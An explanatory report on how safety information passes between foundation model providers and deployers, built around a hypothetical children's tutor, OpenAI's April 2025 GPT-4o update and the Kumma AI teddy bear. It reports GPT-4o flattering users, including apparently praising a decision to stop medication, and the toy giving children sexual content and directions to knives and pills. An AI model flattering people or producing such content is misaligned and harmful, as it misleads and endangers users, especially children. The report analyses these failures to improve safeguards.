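# How safety information should flow between foundation model providers and downstream deployers

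## Why do an application's safeguards depend on the model beneath it?

A foundation model is a general AI model on which many organisations build applications, such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and tutors for schoolchildren. The best-known families are GPT, Claude and Gemini. The provider is the company that makes the model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that builds or runs an application on a model it did not make. Under EU law, a company selling tutoring software built on such a model is a "downstream provider" and the school that buys it is a "deployer", but in ordinary usage "deployer" covers both. The user is the person who types into the application, often without knowing whose model is answering.

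Deployers add their own protections to the models they rent or download. They choose those protections after seeing how a particular model behaves, but another company made that model and can often change it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a directed graph in which each node is a component, such as a model or a dataset, and each arrow is a dependency. The paper uses the term "dispersed control" when the nodes belong to different organisations. Under its strict formal definition, control is dispersed when someone upstream can make a change that no adjustment to the downstream component can undo. Two teams within one company would resolve such a problem together, but a deployer that relies on another company may have to change supplier to get back the behaviour it designed for.

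### How a model reaches a deployer

A deployer can get a model in three common ways, which differ in who can read the traffic and who can alter the model.

The most direct way to use a model is through the provider's own programming interface, or API. The deployer's software sends each request to the provider's servers, including the standing instructions that the deployer puts in front of the user's words. The contract determines how long the provider keeps this content. By default, OpenAI holds logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. Approved customers can keep their content out of those logs, and in exchange they become responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may only show across several interactions, and these can be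 harder to detect without logs. The company's remedy is a system that sends it a narrow safety signal instead of the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

Even a provider with full logs has the model's raw answer but cannot tell whether the deployer's filter blocked it, or whether the reader was a child, unless the deployer shares that information.

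A deployer can also get a model through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies. Who sees the deployer's traffic can then change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described a compulsory setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Under the terms now in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps that material for up to 30 days, may review it, and shares none of it with the model's provider. Customers on the old setting did not have to do anything for this change to take effect. Amazon also runs its own misuse checks, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes, and can suspend customers who break the rules or fail to answer its queries. If an application on Bedrock gives children bad answers, then, Anthropic will not learn of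 it from the traffic, so someone has to report it to Anthropic.

Finally, some providers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and deployers run their own copies. The provider cannot see how those copies are used or change them. Deployers therefore avoid unexpected updates, but they also receive no fixes and lose the filters that run on the provider's servers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two such models from OpenAI, warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in OpenAI's hosted service. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems.

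| Route | What the provider sees | What the provider can change | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Instructions, prompts and raw answers, subject to contract | The model and the filters on its servers | Its instructions, filters and tools, and which of the offered versions it uses |
| Cloud reseller (Bedrock's current terms) | None of the content | The versions it supplies to the reseller | The same as on the API |
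| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing in existing copies | Everything, including the model's training to refuse |

### Two layers of protection in a tutoring application

A company might sell schools a tutoring application for children aged 7 to 11 that runs on a provider's model through the API. Most messages would be about topics like fractions and volcanoes, but some would be risky. A child might mention hurting herself, ask how to keep an online friendship secret from her parents, or want the tutor to be her best friend.

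Model-level safeguards come from the provider, which trains the model to refuse or redirect certain requests and may also run a filter on its own servers. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes the model's written refusals from blocks by the surrounding system, which return an error or nothing. The commercial models in that test showed working protections, while the open-source ones showed no sign of a functioning filter. A deployer's software can easily recognise an error code, but a written refusal looks like any other answer, and its phrasing may change in the next version.

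Application-layer safeguards are those the tutoring company adds. It tells the model in a written instruction that the user is a child, filters both the children's messages and the model's answers, and alerts a teacher when something looks wrong. Anthropic asks organisations that serve minors for measures such as age checks, content filtering and monitoring, saying that they know best how their users will behave. It describes technical aids such as its own child-safety instruction as "not infallible". *Generative AI*, the product safety standards that England's Department for Education issued in January 2026, calls for filtering built into the product, logs of prompts and responses, and alerts to staff. The department accepts that some of its standards "need to be met further up the supply chain", but holds the supplier that deals with the school responsible for making sure they are met.

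Safeguards added on top of a model can increase how often harmful prompts are clearly refused. *EGS* (2026) tested a guardrail for educational use on 801 harmful prompts from school-like settings. Clear refusals rose from 32.67% when the model had only a general safety instruction to 63.87% with the guardrail. More than a third of the prompts still did not receive a clear refusal, although a response that isn't a clear refusal is not necessarily harmful.

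### From 100 failures a month to 900

Suppose, with invented figures, that children send the tutor 50,000 risky requests a month. The model answers 2% of them badly, and the company's filter catches 90% of the bad answers. The share that reaches a child is

0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.002, or 0.2%,

which comes to 100 answers a month. Now the provider replaces the model with a new version. This one answers 6% of risky requests badly, and in different wording, so the same filter catches only 70% of the bad answers:

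0.06 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.018, or 1.8%.

That is 900 answers a month, although the tutoring company has changed nothing. The model fails three times as often, and the filter now misses 30% of the failures instead of 10%. Either change alone would have let 300 failures through, but the two effects multiply.

Suppose the model seems to improve because it now answers only 1% of risky requests badly, but its remaining failures are subtle and the filter catches 60% of them.

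| Model version | Bad answers a month | Blocked by the filter | Reaching a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2% bad, 90% caught) | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Replacement (6% bad, 70% caught) | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 |
| "Safer" replacement (1% bad, 60% caught) | 500 | 300 | 200 |

The company's dashboard shows little besides the blocked answers. With the 6% model, blocks more than double, which should prompt an investigation but could also be taken as a sign that the filter is working well. With the 1% model, the provider could truthfully announce that it had halved the rate of bad answers, and blocks fall by two thirds, but twice as many failures reach children.

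The 90% depended on both the filter and the way one model went wrong. Neither the provider nor the tutoring company can work out the 900 alone. The provider can estimate how often its new version fails, at least on its own tests, but it does not have the company's filter. The company has the filter, but on the day of the change it has no collection of the new version's bad answers to test it on.

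### How much models and filters really vary

Published tests suggest that a shift from 2% to 6% is quite possible. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts that carry a risk to a child before any explicit harm occurs, such as a request for help in impersonating a trusted adult. Unacceptable answers ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, a much wider spread than that shift. These are not rates for ordinary traffic, because every prompt called for the model to decline or redirect, each test was a single exchange, and the models ran without any deployer's safeguards.

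A deployer cannot assume that each model upgrade will improve child safety. GPT-5.5 improved greatly on GPT-5.4 in CAREBench. But Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that on a different benchmark, KORA, GPT-5.4 had scored below the older GPT-5.2, and xAI's Grok models lost about 11 points over three consecutive releases.

Models also fail in different ways, which would cause problems for a filter. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues sorted the bad answers and found that those from Gemini 3.1 Pro were mostly "unsafe redirects," in which the model declines but then offers an alternative that still helps someone with bad intentions. Those from Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 were mostly usable products such as scripts and code. A filter tuned on ready-made grooming scripts could easily miss an unsafe answer that opens with a refusal.

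A filter's detection rate does vary with the material it checks. In *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 12.5% of the harmful answers in one public test set and 69.2% in another. The rate also varies with the kind of harm. *BELLS-O* (2026) found that the omni-moderation model detected 95% of test items in its best categories and 38% in its worst, though the strongest filters in the comparison stayed above 80% in every category. A 90% detection rate is therefore a fair figure for a good filter on familiar material, but a deployer could see rates well below 70%.

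Even a plain instruction that the user is a child affects models differently. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) put the same questions to 13 models with and without one sentence saying that the assistant was responding to a child aged 7 to 11. With no indication that the user was a child, the models scored between 2.74 and 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the sentence raised every model's score above 3.8, and one reached 4.98. The instruction is easy to add and clearly worth including, but how much protection it provides depends on the model. *MinorBench* (2025) found something similar with six earlier models. Strict child-safety instructions sharply increased refusals in most of them, but the reasoning models lagged behind.

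The obvious remedy is for the deployer to retest whenever the model changes, and the Department for Education's standards ask for this before release. Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* describes how the makers of Pebble, a children's product, switched model providers after seeing their benchmark results, then revised their instructions and retested. But Herlin also observes that most product builders have no red team, or staff who attack a system to find its faults. Deployers also need to know that a change is coming in order to retest on time.

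### Thirty agents and three model families

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the best survey of how many applications share this dependence and how much their makers disclose. It covers 30 prominent AI agents, applications in which a model plans and carries out tasks with tools, as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material such as documentation, websites and papers, and ran no experiments of their own. They then gave the companies four weeks to send corrections; 23% responded in some form, and only four of the 30 with substantive comments.

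Almost all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The exceptions are mainly from Chinese developers that run their own models. Leon Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that, as a result, a "safety regression in one model could cascade across hundreds of AI agents". Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different providers. This reduces dependence on any one company, but it also lets a customer put a different model under the same safeguards by changing a setting.

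Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a document on tests and known limits) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that make their own models, and no agent built on another company's model had one.

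For these counts, the annotators recorded facts about the agent but not about the model beneath it, which may have a long system card of its own. "None found" means only that nothing was public, and a customer under contract may receive more. But a system card for the model does not describe the agent's planning, tools and memory, which also shape how the agent behaves. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build agents, runs only on OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and it leaves agent-specific guardrails largely to business customers, who cannot inspect the model.

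The tutoring company is in much the same position as that customer, and four flows of information would change this. At release, the provider needs to disclose how the model fails with children and which protections are not included on the company's chosen route. It also needs to give notice of a new version or server-side filter early enough for the company to test the change before it takes effect. When a bad answer reaches a child, the company has to send the provider an incident report, because on two of the three routes the provider will not otherwise see what happened. Other companies that have built on the same model need a warning too, because their filters may miss the same answers.

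## What happens when the model and the safeguards no longer match?

Safeguards can fail to fit a model because the provider changes the model, the deployer misjudged it from the start, or the deployer modifies or replaces it. OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of a provider change that went wrong, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The clearest example of a deployer misjudging a model is Kumma, a talking teddy bear that a US consumer group first tested later that year. There is less evidence about the effects of deployers' own modifications, though both cases offer some.

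### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) includes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication.

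OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI updates a model with further training, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

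It may not take much to tip the balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, that user feedback scores it two points below, and that feedback carries a share *w* of the total weight. The candid answer then leads by

(1 − *w*) × 1 − *w* × 2 = 1 − 3*w*.

Raising *w* from 0.30 to 0.35 changes the lead from 0.10 to −0.05, so training switches from favouring candour to favouring flattery. Real training involves more signals than this, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.

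OpenAI tested the update before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no test in the launch process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

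By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on 29 April, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the rollback was complete for free users and due to finish for paying users later that day. ChatGPT's behaviour had changed three times in under a week, with the update, the new instructions and the rollback. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, as it had been through OpenAI's earlier updates to its personality and helpfulness.

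OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concedes that its release notes said too little. Neither this account nor OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, mentions businesses that use the models through the API. The Decoder explains that developers could request a model called "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed whatever version ChatGPT was using, and that OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 as the steadier choice. A tutoring company that had picked the "latest" name would have received ChatGPT's changes without editing its own software.

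Its filter probably would not have helped either, because a filter for sexual or violent content is not designed to catch a tutor praising a wrong answer or telling an angry child that she is right to be angry. The company would have had to notice the change in tone itself, as OpenAI's testers partly did.

OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but the promise covers only models in ChatGPT, not the API. The account also gives no figure for how often the model flattered people before and after the update, so an outsider can't tell how much worse the new version was. It does show that a provider with far more testing capacity than most deployers can release a worse version and take days to withdraw it.

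### A teddy bear running on GPT-4o

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside, made by FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of Kumma and other AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four toys, but one could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. It asked the other three about dangerous household objects and mature topics, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

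| Toy | Model, as far as PIRG could establish | Mature topics in brief exchanges | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | GPT-4o by default | Tended to give some information, then redirect | Discussed sexual topics in explicit detail |
| Grok (Curio; unrelated to xAI's model) | Unclear, but OpenAI and Perplexity may receive the child's data | Often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Kept to clear limits on some topics, such as weapons |
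| Miko 3 (Miko) | Unclear | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Retained little between prompts, so conversations hardly developed |

In its default setting, Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. They were most surprised that, once a sexual subject had come up, the bear went into more and more detail and raised sexual topics they had not mentioned.

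A short test would have missed most of this. In August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, OpenAI said publicly that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade as the interaction continues. FoloToy could therefore have known about the problem, but OpenAI was describing ChatGPT and did not specify how long an interaction could run before the safeguards became less reliable, or how much weaker they became.

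Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards hold steady. If each answer has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsuitable (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one unsuitable answer is

1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

in a chat of five answers and

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

in a chat of a hundred. The weakening that OpenAI describes would raise the second figure further. Benchmarks that put one question at a time to a model, as Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' CAREBench does, measure neither effect.

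The other two toys suggest that a deployer can reduce the problem. Murray and colleagues remark that Miko 3's short memory may make it a duller companion, but it also limits how inappropriate subjects can come up. Curio's toy may also depend on OpenAI's technology, yet it refused to discuss weapons even late in a conversation about Norse warriors. PIRG could not establish which models these two toys used, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the toymaker's safeguards.

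It is also unclear what FoloToy got wrong. The company may have believed that GPT-4o would behave well with children, or it may never have checked. PIRG notes that FoloToy's website, unlike those of some competitors, did not claim robust protections. OpenAI could also have confused a toymaker. It told PIRG that no one under 13 may use its models, while its usage policies let other companies build products for children on those models as long as they "keep minors safe".

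### Suspension, return and retest

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. In a statement that appears in FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said "We monitor and enforce" the rules on minors. Whatever that monitoring had detected, OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) also links the suspension to PIRG's findings.

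FoloToy took its AI toys off the market and promised a safety audit of all its products. The audit lasted a week. AFP then found the bear on sale again, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety rules. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that a week seemed "on the short side", but that what mattered was whether the toys now performed better.

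Kumma's safeguards seem to have improved. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. When PIRG tested it once more for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

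It is harder to tell which model was behind the improvement. When sales resumed, the web page where owners choose the bear's model listed two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that the suspension was over, though neither company confirmed it. In 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore gives three possible explanations: the advertising was false, FoloToy had opened an account under another name, or it was running one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes. The third fits poorly with the advertising, since OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-5.1.

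Opening a new account would not have been difficult. PIRG signed up as a developer with five providers, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about what it planned to build. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online that claimed to run on Gemini. If a provider doesn't know which of its customers make toys, it cannot warn those customers when it learns that long conversations weaken its safeguards.

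The same gap makes investigations harder. When PIRG found in December 2025 that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers, OpenAI told Ars Technica that it was looking into whether the toy's maker was using its API. Alilo said it was conducting a detailed review. A year later, two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests, including the bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. OpenAI had warned about long conversations more than a year earlier.

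*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have since withdrawn the toys that PIRG had flagged. In early December 2026, Amazon went further by removing many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). Withdrawing a toy protects future buyers but not families who already own one. More than 155 child-safety groups and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to warn those families and offer refunds.

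### When the deployer changes the model

FoloToy let customers use a web page menu to switch its Kumma bear from GPT-4o to other models, so a parent could put a different model under the company's safeguards. When the bear was set to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it gave the researchers step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, speaking as a friendly toy and reminding them that matches are for grown-ups.

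PIRG's results show why a complaint has to name the model. Murray and colleagues attribute the directions for finding knives, pills and matches to GPT-4o and the match-lighting instructions to Mistral's model. Retraining GPT-4o would therefore not have affected the match-lighting instructions. In the press, Landymore attributed all of these answers to Mistral, while OPB mentioned the match-lighting in its report of OpenAI's suspension without saying that another company's model had produced it. PIRG did not run the same set of questions many times on each model, so its results do not show that one was safer than the other.

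A deployer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on its own examples. A tutoring company might use a few thousand good lessons on fractions. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that also store the provider's training to refuse, so harmless lessons could change how the model responds when a child mentions hurting herself. The provider's published test results would then describe a model the company no longer runs.

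The GPT-4o update gives some reason to take this seriously. OpenAI was also training an existing model further, for purposes that looked beneficial, and it weakened a restraint it had meant to keep. It missed the problem despite automated tests, expert testers and a trial with real users, and most deployers do much less testing. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because OpenAI was adjusting reward signals, whereas a tutoring company would more likely train on example answers. The episode also doesn't show how much ordinary fine-tuning would change refusals.

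### How common are these failures, and do newer models cure them?

None of this evidence, including the two failures among seven toys, shows what share of toys fail, let alone what share of conversations. PIRG chose toys that worried it and asked questions designed to expose faults, and Murray and colleagues call their results "simply a sample" of the answers the toys gave. Adults asked the questions, sometimes persistently, and the researchers accept that a child would be unlikely to ask some of them in the same way.

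Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that rates media and technology for families, found that 27% of AI toys' outputs in its tests were not appropriate for children, although every product had guardrails on sensitive topics. That is high enough to rule out Kumma being an isolated case. But the figure comes from a safety test, so it can't be read as the share in ordinary play. It also doesn't show how many of the bad answers came from a mismatch between model and safeguards, because a toy whose safeguards were always weak would score badly without any change to its model.

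Clean results need similar caution. A toy that fails in one long conversation out of five would still pass a test of ten such conversations about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and one that fails in one out of a hundred would pass about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Kumma's good result in 2026 is evidence of improvement, but a fault too rare for a consumer group to find could still affect many children if the toy sells well. Neither PIRG's 2025 tests nor OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update compares behaviour across languages, so a company that sells a tutor in English and Spanish could not assume that either set of findings holds in both.

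The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. Millions of people use ChatGPT and could see the flattery for themselves, and PIRG could buy Kumma in a shop. A fault in a tool that only one company's staff use may never become public. But the many updates that cause no trouble get no post-mortem, which makes updates look more dangerous than they are.

That last point supports the reasonable objection that newer models are usually safer, so most changes help deployers, and elaborate warnings about them may do more harm than good by encouraging companies to stay on old versions. Kumma is the best example in its favour. The bear failed on GPT-4o, and OpenAI presented the later GPT-5 as safer. Landymore thought FoloToy's overhaul consisted largely of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If so, a toymaker that had refused to upgrade would have kept the worse product. But FoloToy says it also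 changed its own safeguards, and OpenAI denies that the company had regained access, so we can't confidently credit the newer model with the improvement.

Benchmarks do not show that newer model versions are consistently better, since on CAREBench and KORA some scored better than their predecessors and others worse. The GPT-4o update looked like an improvement over the previous version on the measures OpenAI had chosen.

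The objection is probably right about the average change, at least for the harms that providers test, and it is a good argument against staying on an old model indefinitely. But a deployer has to deal with each change individually, in an application the provider has not tested, and a good average does not show which update will make a tutor flatter children or produce output that gets past its filter. OpenAI could not identify a bad update in April 2025 even with its test results, and its customers had only the release notes.

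## What do providers tell deployers today?

Providers publish several documents for their customers, of which release notes are the shortest. A model card or system card describes the model, the provider's tests and the known limits. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. Developer guides explain how to connect to the model and write instructions for it, and a retirement notice gives the date an old version will stop working. Providers publish their measurements of the model's behavior mainly in the card, so a company making a tutor for children aged 7 to 11 would have to start there.

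### From two pages to three hundred

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. This one- or two-page record would accompany a trained model. It would list the uses the model's makers intended and those they advised against, and give separate error rates for different groups of people, such as older and younger women. One of the paper's two worked examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs.

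A short model card can cover most of the ways a smile detector fails, because the detector does only one thing. People use foundation models for thousands of things, and the cards have grown accordingly. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) puts that card at 150 pages. By June 2026, the card for Claude Fable 5 had reached 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, where the reviewer admits that at such a length you have to "skip over various things".

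Much of the extra length concerns dangers that a maker of tutoring software can do little about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to about 210 pages. About 40 of those pages cover capabilities and 27 cover the model's own welfare, with long chapters on weapons, hacking and whether the model might evade oversight. Child safety takes up less than three pages. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same week, the section on users under 18 runs from page 10 to page 12, and at least 60 more pages follow.

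### The bare model and the provider's own product

In those few pages of its card, Anthropic reports testing Fable 5.1 both on the API with no standing instruction, or "system prompt", and inside claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, with the system prompt Anthropic writes for it. Some tests consisted of a single message. In others, a second model played a user who steered the conversation towards harm over several messages, and Fable 5.1 passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

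| Share of Fable 5.1's answers or conversations that passed | API, no instruction | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all 16 policy areas | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single harmful requests, child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Long conversations, child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Long conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

The scoring rules for long conversations differ by subject, so the useful comparison is across each row, not between the 84% and the 60%. For child safety, the two figures for single requests are nearly identical, but 16% of long conversations went wrong on the API and none did on claude.ai. A company that looked only at single requests would miss that difference.

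Anthropic's instruction accounts for the difference, and the tutoring company does not get it automatically. The company could copy the text, which Anthropic publishes, but Anthropic uses it on claude.ai, which admits only adults. Anthropic also explains some of the instruction's contents. Before launch, it added wording to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user insists that it is. The instruction already barred the model from suggesting substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes.

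The tutor's results could be better or worse than the figures in either column, because the company will write its own instruction for children. The tests also left out the checks that Anthropic normally runs on its own servers. Anthropic reports that these checks reduced some of the failures on the API, but gives no figure for long conversations with the checks on.

The margins of error matter too. If ±14 points is an ordinary 95% interval and the conversations were independent of one another, the number of self-harm conversations was roughly

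0.60 × 0.40 × (1.96 ÷ 0.14)² ≈ 47.

The same calculation for child safety gives about 143. Samples of that size are large enough to show that the claude.ai instruction makes a real difference, but too small for the company to tell whether Fable 5.1, at 60% on self-harm, is better or worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5, at 69% (±9).

"Child safety" also means something narrower here than a tutoring company might assume. Under this heading, Anthropic mostly describes behaviour by people who might want to harm children: requests for abusive material, attempts to make child marriage seem normal, and questions about grooming tactics under an academic or protective pretext. The 84% does not measure how often the model responds suitably to a nine-year-old who wants the tutor to be her best friend.

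The card's written descriptions of failures may be its most useful part for someone designing a filter. On illegal drugs, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give an injection dose, then described how to make the injection safer. On self-harm, it sometimes agreed that hurting oneself can bring relief, in answers that otherwise discouraged it and directed the user to human help. The drug answers resemble the "unsafe redirects" that CAREBench found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a filter could easily misclassify the self-harm answers as supportive. Anthropic does not count how often each kind of failure occurs, so a deployer can't tell which to prepare for first.

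The figures also show a new version doing worse than the last one for API customers but about the same for the provider's own users. On single harmful requests across all 16 areas, the share of unsafe answers on the API rose from 3.06% with Fable 5 to 5.33% with Fable 5.1. On claude.ai it was 0.46% before and 0.47% after, so a tutoring company that judged the upgrade by trying it there would not have noticed the change. The increase in real harm is probably smaller than the API figures suggest, because Anthropic grades strictly and many of the answers it marked as unsafe discouraged drug use.

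Deployers can also easily pick the wrong numbers. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and a tutoring company would buy Fable. But where this chapter distinguishes the two names, "Mythos 5.1" means results on the API and "Fable 5.1" means results on claude.ai. A company that searches the document for the product it bought could therefore find the more flattering claude.ai figures instead of the API figures.

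### OpenAI's tests for users under 18

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its main safety tests without "system-level safeguards", meaning the protections around the model. This makes the results useful to deployers who will not have all of those protections. But OpenAI ran the tests for users under 18 with "U18 protections in place".

Some of those protections are part of the model, which OpenAI trained to apply stricter limits when the user is known or predicted to be under 18. Others are features of ChatGPT, such as encouraging teenagers to take breaks and giving parents tools to manage their children's use. The section does not explain how a business using the API would tell the model that a user is a child, or which of the protections would then apply. Unlike Anthropic's API column, it also gives no results with the protections off. The tutoring company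 therefore can't tell how much of the good performance it would get.

The subjects are closer to its needs, though. OpenAI tested six areas, including self-harm, sexual content, dangerous challenges and emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. Emotional reliance is the worry with a child who wants the tutor to be her best friend. But OpenAI wrote these standards for teenagers, and the tutor's users are 7 to 11. OpenAI also deliberately chose hard cases, and it warns against using the scores to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

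A company cannot choose between the two models from their cards, because each provider wrote its own tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that providers rarely publish frontier models' results on shared benchmarks for responsible AI. To compare the two models, the company would have to use third-party tests such as CAREBench and KORA.

### Cards that arrive late or change

A model card helps deployers only if it is available when they are deciding whether to use the model. According to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

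Anthropic and OpenAI publish more promptly, then revise. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the labels on several charts and revised its description of one safeguard, according to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. OpenAI made six entries in the change log for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 alone, including one to correct health scores after a misconfigured test. The companies deserve credit for these corrections, but a deployer who relies on a card saved on launch day would be using figures that the provider has since withdrawn.

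OpenAI also notes that when it compares a new model with older ones, the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it first tested. So the card published at a model's launch can describe a version that customers no longer use.

New models also follow quickly. Anthropic announced its next version on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, each less than eleven weeks after the previous card. Mowshowitz has read many of these cards and concentrates on what is new, so *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the training chapter, which had not meaningfully changed, in one sentence. A tutoring company also needs someone to pick out what has changed, on a different set of subjects, but probably has nobody to do it.

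### What the tutoring company can and can't find out

The table below compares the company's main questions with the two cards' material on safety and children and with the providers' usage policies. "Own product" means the answer describes the provider's chat service and may not apply to the API.

| What the company needs to know | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card | Usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|
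| How often does the model fail in long conversations? | Answered for the bare model and for its own product | Answered for self-harm; own product for under-18s | Omitted |
| How does it answer children aged 7 to 11? | Omitted | Omitted; the standards are for teenagers | Omitted |
| What do its bad answers look like? | Answered in words, without counts | Subjects only in the under-18 section | Omitted |
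| Which protections are missing on the API? | Partly answered | Partly answered | Omitted |
| Does it behave as well in Spanish? | Omitted; the tests cover seven other languages | Omitted from the under-18 section | Omitted |
| What must the company add? | Brief advice | Omitted from the under-18 section | Answered in general terms |

As for the Spanish row, Anthropic tested single harmful requests in seven other languages (English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian) but reports only pooled results. It also warns that the quality of the model's output varies by language. A company that sells the tutor in English and French would therefore have no separate figure for either language, even though both were tested.

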